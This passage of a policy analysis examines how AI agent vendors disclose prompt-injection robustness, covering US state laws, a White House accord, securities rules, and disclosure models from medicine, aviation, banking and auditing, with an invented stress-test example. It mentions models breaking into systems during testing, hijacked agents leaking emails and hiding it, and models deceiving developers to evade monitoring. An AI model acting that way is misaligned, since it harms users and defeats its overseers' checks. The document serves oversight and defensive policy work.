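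Large developers must also publish a framework for managing these risks, and the state can fine them for not following it. If a developer wrote injection tests into its framework, it would be legally obliged to run them, so a cautious developer has a reason to promise less.

Most hijackings would not be reportable either. The RAISE Act lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
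- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An agent that leaks emails or pays the wrong person doesn't fit any of these. The break-ins that Anthropic and others disclosed in 2026 probably don't either, since they caused no known injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage.

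An earlier version of the RAISE Act had a broader list of incidents. It included critical failures of technical controls, according to the National Law Review, and unauthorised use of a frontier model, according to the law firm Jones Walker. A hijacked agent could have counted as either. New York dropped this wording in March 2026, when it aligned the law with California's.

New York kept a shorter deadline than California, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so it can't wait for a full investigation. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

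Buyers won't see these reports. New York exempts them from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2028. A customer could learn that several incidents took place but not whether its own vendor was involved.

### Who checks compliance, and who falls outside

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the attorney general can sue. New York has created an office within its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help that office review companies' frameworks and will evaluate advanced AI systems itself. The centre's findings could be useful to buyers if it publishes them.

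New York's attorney general can seek the fines in the table only from large developers, although smaller frontier developers must report incidents too. Large developers must also keep a current disclosure statement on file, and can face a fine of $1,000 for each day without one.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers.

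The California and New York laws both leave out most companies that build agents on other developers' models. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that buying an ordinary AI application doesn't by itself make a business a covered developer. Renting a model through an API doesn't involve training one. Fine-tuning is less clear, because the RAISE Act counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in later modifications. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, which seems to exclude a company that only fine-tunes.

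Even some leading models may fall outside these laws. Kaplan (2026) discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* a clarification that this includes reinforcement learning, which the RAISE Act also counts. These models would not be frontier models in either state, no matter how many businesses use them as agents. Anthropic would have no duty to publish transparency reports for them, though it does publish system cards.

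The EU's presumption starts at a tenth of that amount, so it probably covers more of them. Any threshold based on computation will miss a growing number of capable models as training becomes more efficient.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency, as the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains, though Trump called it morally binding.

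The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. One aim is to ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that this language followed the disclosures of break-ins during testing.

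The companies set dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, but only to "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The article lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

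Auditors under the accord are to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. That wording could cover attacking an agent repeatedly and counting how many attacks the monitoring missed, or only confirming that the monitoring was switched on and that someone read the alerts. The accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

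The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company's controls will follow its own internal standards, so if a company set a low standard, an auditor could truthfully find that its controls worked as intended. A buyer would then have something close to a compliance certificate but no measure of how often attacks succeed.

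The auditors are to report to the board committee. The accord does not commit companies to publishing the findings, though they could choose to do so. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The evaluators are to verify safety practices and report incidents. This would be a stronger check than the accord requires, particularly if they could publish without Anthropic's approval.

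The government has been no more open about its own reviews. In June, Trump gave officials until 1 August to complete a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House wouldn't say whether it planned to publish the framework.

The accord also leaves out vendors such as HubSpot, Perplexity, Microsoft and Amazon. An audit of OpenAI's controls might cover the model inside HubSpot's Breeze agent, but it wouldn't show whether HubSpot had set up the agent safely.

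### Securities law

US securities law requires listed companies, including HubSpot, Google and Meta, to tell investors about material risks, whether or not they trained the model their agents use. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

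A hijacked agent that exposed the records of thousands of customers could meet the materiality test. The disclosure would be public, unlike a report to New York's new office. But the test protects investors, and a leak that was disastrous for one small customer might not matter to the shareholders of a company the size of Google.

An attack success rate is even less likely to appear in a filing. A company can warn investors that attackers may manipulate its agents and still not report how often attacks succeed in tests. Such a filing is useful mainly as evidence that the company knew about the risk. If the company knew of a serious weakness and misled investors about it, the regulator or the investors could sue.

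### Work towards a common test

None of the laws contains an official test, though they leave room for one. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. White & Case reports that many of the technical standards for high-risk systems are still in development, and that the postponement is meant to give businesses time to understand and apply them.

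In the United States, NIST took an early step in January 2026 by requesting comments. In February its AI centre, CAISI, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards for agents. For now, the closest thing to a common test is Gray Swan's benchmark of stored injections, which is a company's product, not an official standard.

A national standard for testing agents could gain some legal force through the state laws. In New York, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards, and the state can fine them for not following those frameworks. The new office can also consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so it might be able to ask large developers for injection results without a new law. Most companies that only build agents on those developers' models would still be exempt.

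## Disclosure standards proposed from medicine, transport and finance

The law sets no common test for agents, but other industries have long had to report their failures. Researchers, regulators and companies have proposed copying several of these reporting systems for AI. Most of the proposals concern AI in general, and only a few deal with agents.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* compares eight fields, from civil aviation to nanoscience. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, concludes that no analogy fits AI perfectly. Strict testing before release, as with aircraft and medicines, gives strong assurance but adapts slowly. Testing in cybersecurity and banking is more flexible, and regulators in those fields may use the results to learn about risks rather than to punish.

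A disclosure system for agents would need a common definition of failure, so that vendors count the same events, and a known denominator, meaning the number of attempts, scenarios or tasks in which the failures occurred. It would also need some protection from selective reporting, because a vendor could otherwise run five tests and publish only the best one. Finally, someone outside the company would have to check the result. The table shows roughly how well each system meets these four needs in its own field.

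| System | Common definition of failure | Known denominator | Protection from selective reporting | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered clinical trials | Fixed for each trial | Patients enrolled | Strong | Regulators and journals |
| Drug and device reports | Yes, for serious harm | No | Weak | Regulator |
| Crash reports for automated cars | Yes, for crashes | Often missing | Moderate | Regulator |
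| Aviation investigations | Yes, for accidents | Flights | Strong for accidents | Independent investigators |
| Bank stress tests | Capital below a set level | All banks in the test | Strong | Supervisor |
| Audited accounts | Accounting rules | The company's whole year | Moderate | Auditor paid by the company |
| Coordinated flaw disclosure | Partly | No | Moderate | Whoever found the flaw |

### Registering a test before running it

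Before enrolling the first patient in a clinical trial, the organisers normally record in a public register what they will test, on how many people, and which outcome they will use to judge whether the treatment worked. If they later report a different outcome, readers can see the change. Under trial reporting guidelines, researchers should also report harms alongside benefits.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials of an AI system and publishes only the one with a positive result. Registration is meant to prevent this. A vendor could do the same with three injection tests without making a false statement in its system card.

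*Evaluation Cards* (2026) cites PREP-Eval, a proposed protocol for registering and reporting evaluations of AI in general. A few research teams already register their tests. One of them built *IatroBench*, a benchmark of how often language models leave out medical information that a patient needs, and also published a table of departures from its registered plan.

*IatroBench* (2026) reports several departures from its registered plan. The plan was to test the models without standing instructions, but the study added a generic one. The plan also required a structured evaluation of every response in the main phase, but only 245 of 3,600 received one. Finally, the plan excluded empty replies, but the study counted those from GPT-5.2 as omissions. Under the registered rule, the first hypothesis held for five of the six models but not for GPT-5.2. Without the registration, readers could not have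 discovered that the result for GPT-5.2 depended on a change of scoring.

Registration can also work for a product that keeps changing. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes how the developers of a content-writing system tested it. Before the formal test, they fixed the dataset, the scoring rules and the stopping point, limited how many changes they could make to the system, and kept every failed attempt. They could not tune a later version on test data they had already seen and then present the same data as independent evidence. OpenAI's injection test of GPT-6 Astra would not meet a similar standard for attackers, because OpenAI had trained the model against the attacker used in the test.

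Registration would be harder to enforce for AI agent tests than for clinical trials. Leading medical journals refuse to publish unregistered trials, but a vendor publishes its own system card, without an editor who could refuse it. A clinical trial also takes months or years and involves many people, so it is hard to hide. A vendor can run an injection test in an afternoon and register it after seeing the result. Registration would therefore protect buyers only if an outsider held the scenarios or could inspect the vendor's logs.

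### Reports of harm from drugs, devices and cars

Clinical trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports once a drug or device is on sale. In the United States, manufacturers must report certain serious events, while reporting is generally voluntary for patients and doctors.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes a similar, government-run system for AI in general. Developers would have to report certain harms, and users could do so voluntarily. The report recommends starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms, because systems in other fields have collected so many minor reports that the important ones were hard to find. Regulators would revise the list as they learned more.

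Such reports are attractive mainly because they can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. But a patient who falls ill usually knows something is wrong, whereas a user whose agent has forwarded private emails may never find out, especially if the attack also made the agent hide it. *The California Report* acknowledges that whoever has to report an event must be able to detect it, and that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with vaccine reactions.

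Adverse-event reports also come without a reliable count of how many people took the drug, so regulators use them to decide what to investigate rather than to calculate how often the drug causes harm. Reports about agents would have the same limit.

The report describes the cost of incident reporting as limited because a company pays only when something goes wrong, but it also cites an estimate that running the US government's mandatory cyber-incident reporting system would cost billions of dollars over ten years. The report projects that the benefits will be larger than the cost.

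One of its suggestions is that a developer might be exempt from some mandatory reports if it tested its product well before release and published a summary. This would reward vendors for publishing tests, but it would also remove reports when the tests had missed something. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed the severe behaviour behind its models' break-ins, so an exemption based on those checks would have been a mistake.

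*The California Report* also names the US system for reporting vehicle defects as a precedent. Two reporting systems for automated cars are also useful comparisons, though the report does not propose either for AI. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. A crash is a fairly clear event, but the order does not collect the distance each company's cars have driven. A company whose cars send back detailed data will also learn of more crashes than one whose cars do not, so it may look worse.

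California has required companies testing automated cars to report the miles they drove and the number of times the system failed or the safety driver had to take over for safety. These disengagement reports provide a denominator, but each company decides which takeovers were necessary. Suppose that drivers took over 50 times in 100,000 miles. A company that counted all 50 would report one disengagement per 2,000 miles, while one that excluded 40 as merely cautious would report one per 10,000. An AI agent vendor that decided for itself which hijackings were serious enough to count could lower its reported attack success rate in the same way.

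### Confidential reports and independent investigators

In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report errors and near misses in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system on behalf of the aviation regulator. This arrangement keeps the reports at a distance from the people who could punish the pilot. The National Transportation Safety Board separately investigates accidents and publishes its findings.

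*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to change incident reporting under the EU's AI Act, which covers AI in general. Companies could report incidents without automatically exposing themselves to liability, and independent authorities would investigate. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) proposes a global database of serious AI incidents in finance that would protect confidential business information. The paper also notes that aviation's protection from discipline does not cover gross negligence.

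*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that aviation inspired the AI incident databases, but that they lack specialist teams like aviation's to establish what happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that collecting reports doesn't by itself reduce risk, and that analysis of the causes of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

The break-ins of 2026 are a good argument for independent investigators. Anthropic examined its own incidents and later withdrew its first explanation, while Google has given only a brief account of three incidents. An outside body with a right to the transcripts could have examined all the developers' incidents by the same method. It could also have run the same model from the same moment many times, which a crash investigator cannot do with a crash.

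Aviation's confidentiality rules transfer less well to AI agents. They mainly protect individuals, who might otherwise hide mistakes others could learn from. Protecting a vendor from liability could leave a customer to pay for the damage. A sensible compromise would keep an employee's report of a data leak out of disciplinary proceedings but let the customer sue over the leak itself. Airlines also share an interest in safety because a crash frightens every airline's passengers, whereas an agent vendor may gain customers when a competitor's agent leaks data.

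Aviation also shows how an outside check can become a formality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes how the US regulator had delegated so much authority that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts for its 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure from management.

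### Bank stress tests

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis. Tarullo (2024) stresses that the test is forward-looking. It applies an unfavourable scenario to what the bank holds now, while ordinary rules assign a risk to each kind of loan based on past losses.

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for Microsoft, Judge explains how bank stress tests work. The regulator typically writes the scenario, such as a deep recession with high unemployment and falling asset prices. The bank supplies its data, and the regulator uses its own model to calculate how much capital (the equity that absorbs losses) the bank would have left. A bank that would have too little usually has to build up more by paying less to its shareholders.

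This design meets the four needs better than any other system in the table. Every bank faces the same scenario, remaining capital defines failure, and the bank can't choose which result to publish. In an injection test designed the same way, an outsider would choose the scenarios, the attacker and the number of attempts, then publish every vendor's results.

No one has proposed exactly this for agent vendors. Most proposals for AI stress tests concern the financial system. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in January that a UK parliamentary committee wanted regulators to test how financial firms would cope with market shocks caused by AI. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) replied for the Bank of England that it was analysing AI scenarios and working to include them in its cyber and operational tests. The Bank is also simulating AI agents that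 trade in financial markets, to find out when they might all buy or sell at once.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes a "Macroprudential AI Stress Test". Regulators would measure how similar financial firms' AI models are and require extra capital where the models are likely to fail together. This would help protect markets, but a buyer would not learn from it whether an email can hijack a particular agent.

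The Global Treasurer's *Why the UK is mulling a centralised testing regime for banking AI* (April 2026) reported that the Bank of England and the government were considering a common test of general-purpose models, so that each bank would not have to examine them alone. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) deals specifically with agents, starting with the case of a single institution that hands a decision to an agent. It favours reverse stress testing, which starts from a failure and works backwards to the conditions that would cause it. For an agent with access to a company's payments, a tester would start with a large transfer to a stranger and look for any combination of emails, permissions and user requests that could lead to it. The method suits agents because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios in advance.

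The results of ordinary stress tests depend heavily on the scenario. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after interest rates rose abruptly, but according to ABA Banking Journal, the 2022 scenarios did not include such a rise. A bank could have passed those tests and still been vulnerable to rising rates, much as an agent can resist every attack in a stored test set and then fail against a new one.

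A test can also be too easy. When all 32 banks passed one of the Federal Reserve's stress tests, American Banker's *Stress testing the stress tests* compared it to a class in which every student gets an A. A test of AI agents in which no attack succeeds may be too easy in the same way.

Judge's account of the first US tests, in 2009, suggests that honest results also depend on having a remedy ready. Regulators were willing to be strict because Congress had already provided $700 billion, some of which could rescue any bank that turned out to be weak. Without that money, they might have hesitated to reveal bad news. Someone who publishes a poor result for an agent would likewise need a remedy to offer the agent's customers, such as tighter default permissions until the vendor fixes the weakness.

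The biggest difference between banks and AI agents is that agents have no equivalent of capital. A bank's losses from bad loans and falling bonds all reduce the same equity, so the regulator can add them up. A leaked file, a mistaken payment and a wrongly blocked request have no common unit, so reporting an agent's results will always require several figures.

### Audited accounts and audit cards

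Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check the most capable AI developers in the way they check listed companies. A listed company prepares its accounts under common rules, and an auditor inspects private records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are reliable. Under the proposal, the system card takes the place of the accounts, and auditors check both its claims and the developer's safety practices. The proposal covers AI in general, including models used only internally.

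Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe a particular system. The second requires more access to private information and covers more of the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. The researchers treat METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first audits at the first level. They recommend that level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

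Stating the level would help because "audited" could otherwise mean anything from reading a document to months of testing. Accountants have struggled with this for decades. Much of the public believes an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less.

Accounting also shows the risk of having a company pay its own examiner. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. The danger may be worse in AI, which has only a handful of leading developers to audit. They propose that auditors disclose financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, have the power to remove an auditor's accreditation. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or could sell audits, so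 they have an interest in the idea, but these safeguards would restrict their own employers.

The comparison with financial auditing fails because AI agent vendors have no equivalent of the detailed rules accountants use to decide what counts as revenue. Two vendors can define a successful attack differently and both pass an audit. An auditor could truthfully confirm that a vendor had calculated its 99% figure correctly, even if the test was easy. Brundage and colleagues partly address this by asking auditors to choose their own measures as well as checking the company's.

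A less demanding proposal is to standardise what every test report must contain. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for evaluations of AI in general. It covers who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Testers would also have to justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and say when the result will go out of date.

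Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on these points, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for stating the limitations of the test, at 1.30, and lowest for describing how the testers were chosen and paid, at 0.15. Only three reports included any information on how testers were chosen and paid, and none gave a full account. The scores measure openness, not quality, so a report that nobody had reviewed could still get full marks if it disclosed this and explained why.

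A checklist makes omissions visible, but a vendor can still fill in every line for its best test and leave the others unpublished. A checklist for agents would also need entries that most model tests lack. Qi and colleagues recommend considering how often an agent violated its constraints and how complete the record of its steps is, in addition to the attack success rate, when deciding whether to release it.

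Companies could report some test results in their financial accounts. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) proposes that companies tell investors about the risks of AI in general, including how many adversarial tests they ran, how often, and with what results. Investors could compare companies only if they all tested with the same attack budget. Private vendors would not file these reports.

### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

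In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately and publishes after allowing time for a fix, as happened with EchoLeak. The prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to act quickly.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the practice to AI flaws in general, including those unrelated to security. It compares 12 existing reporting systems and finds that only three allowed anonymous reports and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many collected only the model's name, although a developer also needs to know the version and whether the person reporting the flaw used it through an app, an API or another company's product.

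Longpre and colleagues propose a single form, FLARE-AI, for reporting a problem to several developers and databases at once. This is particularly useful for prompt injection, because an attack that works on one model often works on others, and there is little sign that developers pass reports on to competitors. The form requires only six answers and asks for more where they are relevant. Forty-nine experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commented on the design. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

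Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testers of AI in general should learn from security by examining the whole system, tracking each problem, and confirming that a fix doesn't cause a new one. They criticise tests that look for flaws in the model alone. Testing the whole system is clearly right for agents, since a weakness can lie in the browser or the permissions around the model.

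Coordinated disclosure assumes that the vendor can eventually fix the flaw. Prompt injection often has no complete fix, so it may never be safe to publish an attack that works widely. Like adverse-event reports, flaw reports also have no denominator, so they are useful for getting weaknesses fixed but not for comparing vendors.

### Objections and replies

One fair objection to treating an attack success rate like the effect of a drug is that attackers adapt. A drug usually works about as well the year after its trial, with exceptions such as antibiotics, to which bacteria become resistant. An agent's result can go out of date as soon as someone finds a better attack. Brundage and colleagues therefore point to penetration testers, who look for unexpected ways in rather than just working through a list. A common standard can fix the number of attempts and the attacker's access while letting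 the attacks change. Results from different years would then not be strictly comparable unless the tester also re-ran an older agent against the new attacks.

Products change weekly, and a vendor can't commission a six-month audit for every update. Brundage and colleagues accept this and propose listing the conditions under which each finding holds and letting the finding lapse when they change. Automated tests would cover the fast-changing parts of the product, and deeper reviews would cover slower-moving matters such as company policy. The objection is also weaker than it sounds, because a vendor that tests its updates before release already has results to publish, and releasing untested updates is a more serious problem than a lack of disclosure.

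Publishing details of flaws helps attackers. Longpre and colleagues admit that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be an attractive target, so FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally. *The California Report* recommends publishing general information about risks but giving affected companies advance notice of specific vulnerabilities. Vendors could follow that recommendation by publishing rates and withholding the text of attacks.

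In banking, the company taking the test can exploit the disclosed details too. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) favours more disclosure of stress tests but thinks there can be too much, because banks respond strategically. American Action Forum's *The evolution of bank stress testing and the significance of opening scenarios* raises a similar concern about a plan to let the public comment on scenarios, since predictable scenarios carry their own risks. For agents, the best arrangement would be to publish the rules and results but keep the next set of scenarios secret from vendors.

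**Disclosure is harder for small vendors.** A large developer can afford a security team and an auditor, while a ten-person company building on its model may not. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that machine-readable reporting may favour large organisations. The usual response is to ask less of small companies. The Systemic Risk Centre, for example, suggests stress tests every year for the largest banks and every other year for the next tier. *The California Report* would instead require less paperwork for less severe incidents.

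Brundage and colleagues add that businesses could rely on an audit of the model their product is built on. That would reduce the cost, but the audit would not cover the tools and permissions the small vendor chooses, so the finished agent would still need at least a short test. Company size is also a poor guide to risk, since a small company's agent may have access to thousands of mailboxes.

### A robustness score rewritten as a stress test

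The following example is an illustration, and the vendor, the checker and all the numbers are invented. A vendor advertises an office agent that is "99.7% robust to prompt injection". In a disclosure modelled on a bank stress test, the score would come with these terms, which the checker registers before the test:

| Item | What the vendor discloses |
|---|---|
| Product | Office agent, version 4.2, with default permissions |
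| Definition of failure | The agent completes the attacker's action, whether or not it tells the user |
| Ordinary conditions | 1,000 office tasks with no attack |
| Adverse conditions | 200 scenarios, chosen by the checker and unknown to the vendor |
| Attack budget | Ten attempts per scenario |
| Attackers | A fixed list of known attacks, then an adaptive attacker not used to train the agent |
| Limit set beforehand | With safeguards on, the adaptive attacker may succeed in at most 10% of scenarios |
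| Checker | Example Test Laboratory, paid by the vendor but free to publish |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or when the model, safeguards or default permissions change |

The checker then runs everything twice, with the safeguards off and on.

| Result | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |
| Ordinary tasks stopped by a false block | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
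| Known attacks: attempts that succeeded | 40 of 2,000 (2%) | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) |
| Adaptive attacks: attempts that succeeded | 240 of 2,000 (12%) | 60 of 2,000 (3%) |
| Adaptive attacks: scenarios with at least one success | 70 of 200 (35%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Of those, scenarios with irreversible harm | 19 | 5 |
| User's task completed under adaptive attack, without the attacker's action | 1,400 of 2,000 (70%) | 1,500 of 2,000 (75%) |

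The advertised 99.7% is accurate, but it comes from the most favourable of the four attack tests, in which six of 2,000 known attacks succeeded with the safeguards on. An adaptive attacker with ten attempts succeeds against the same product in 12% of scenarios.

The agent fails the test because the checker had set the limit at 10%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 8% to 17%, so the true rate could be below the limit. The vendor can say so and ask for a larger test, but it can't change the limit afterwards.

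The safeguards cut the number of scenarios in which attacks succeed from 70 to 24, but they also stop one in 25 ordinary tasks. A company that uses the agent to sort newsletters might accept the risk of turning them off, while one that lets it make payments would probably keep them on despite the interruptions. For a business building its own product on the vendor's model without the safeguards, the left-hand column is the relevant starting point.

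The exercise takes 10,000 runs of the agent. At an assumed $1 each, the runs would cost $10,000, excluding the checker's fee. That would be a negligible expense for a large vendor. A small vendor could halve the number of scenarios and attempts of each kind, but it would have to publish the smaller numbers and accept a wider margin of error.
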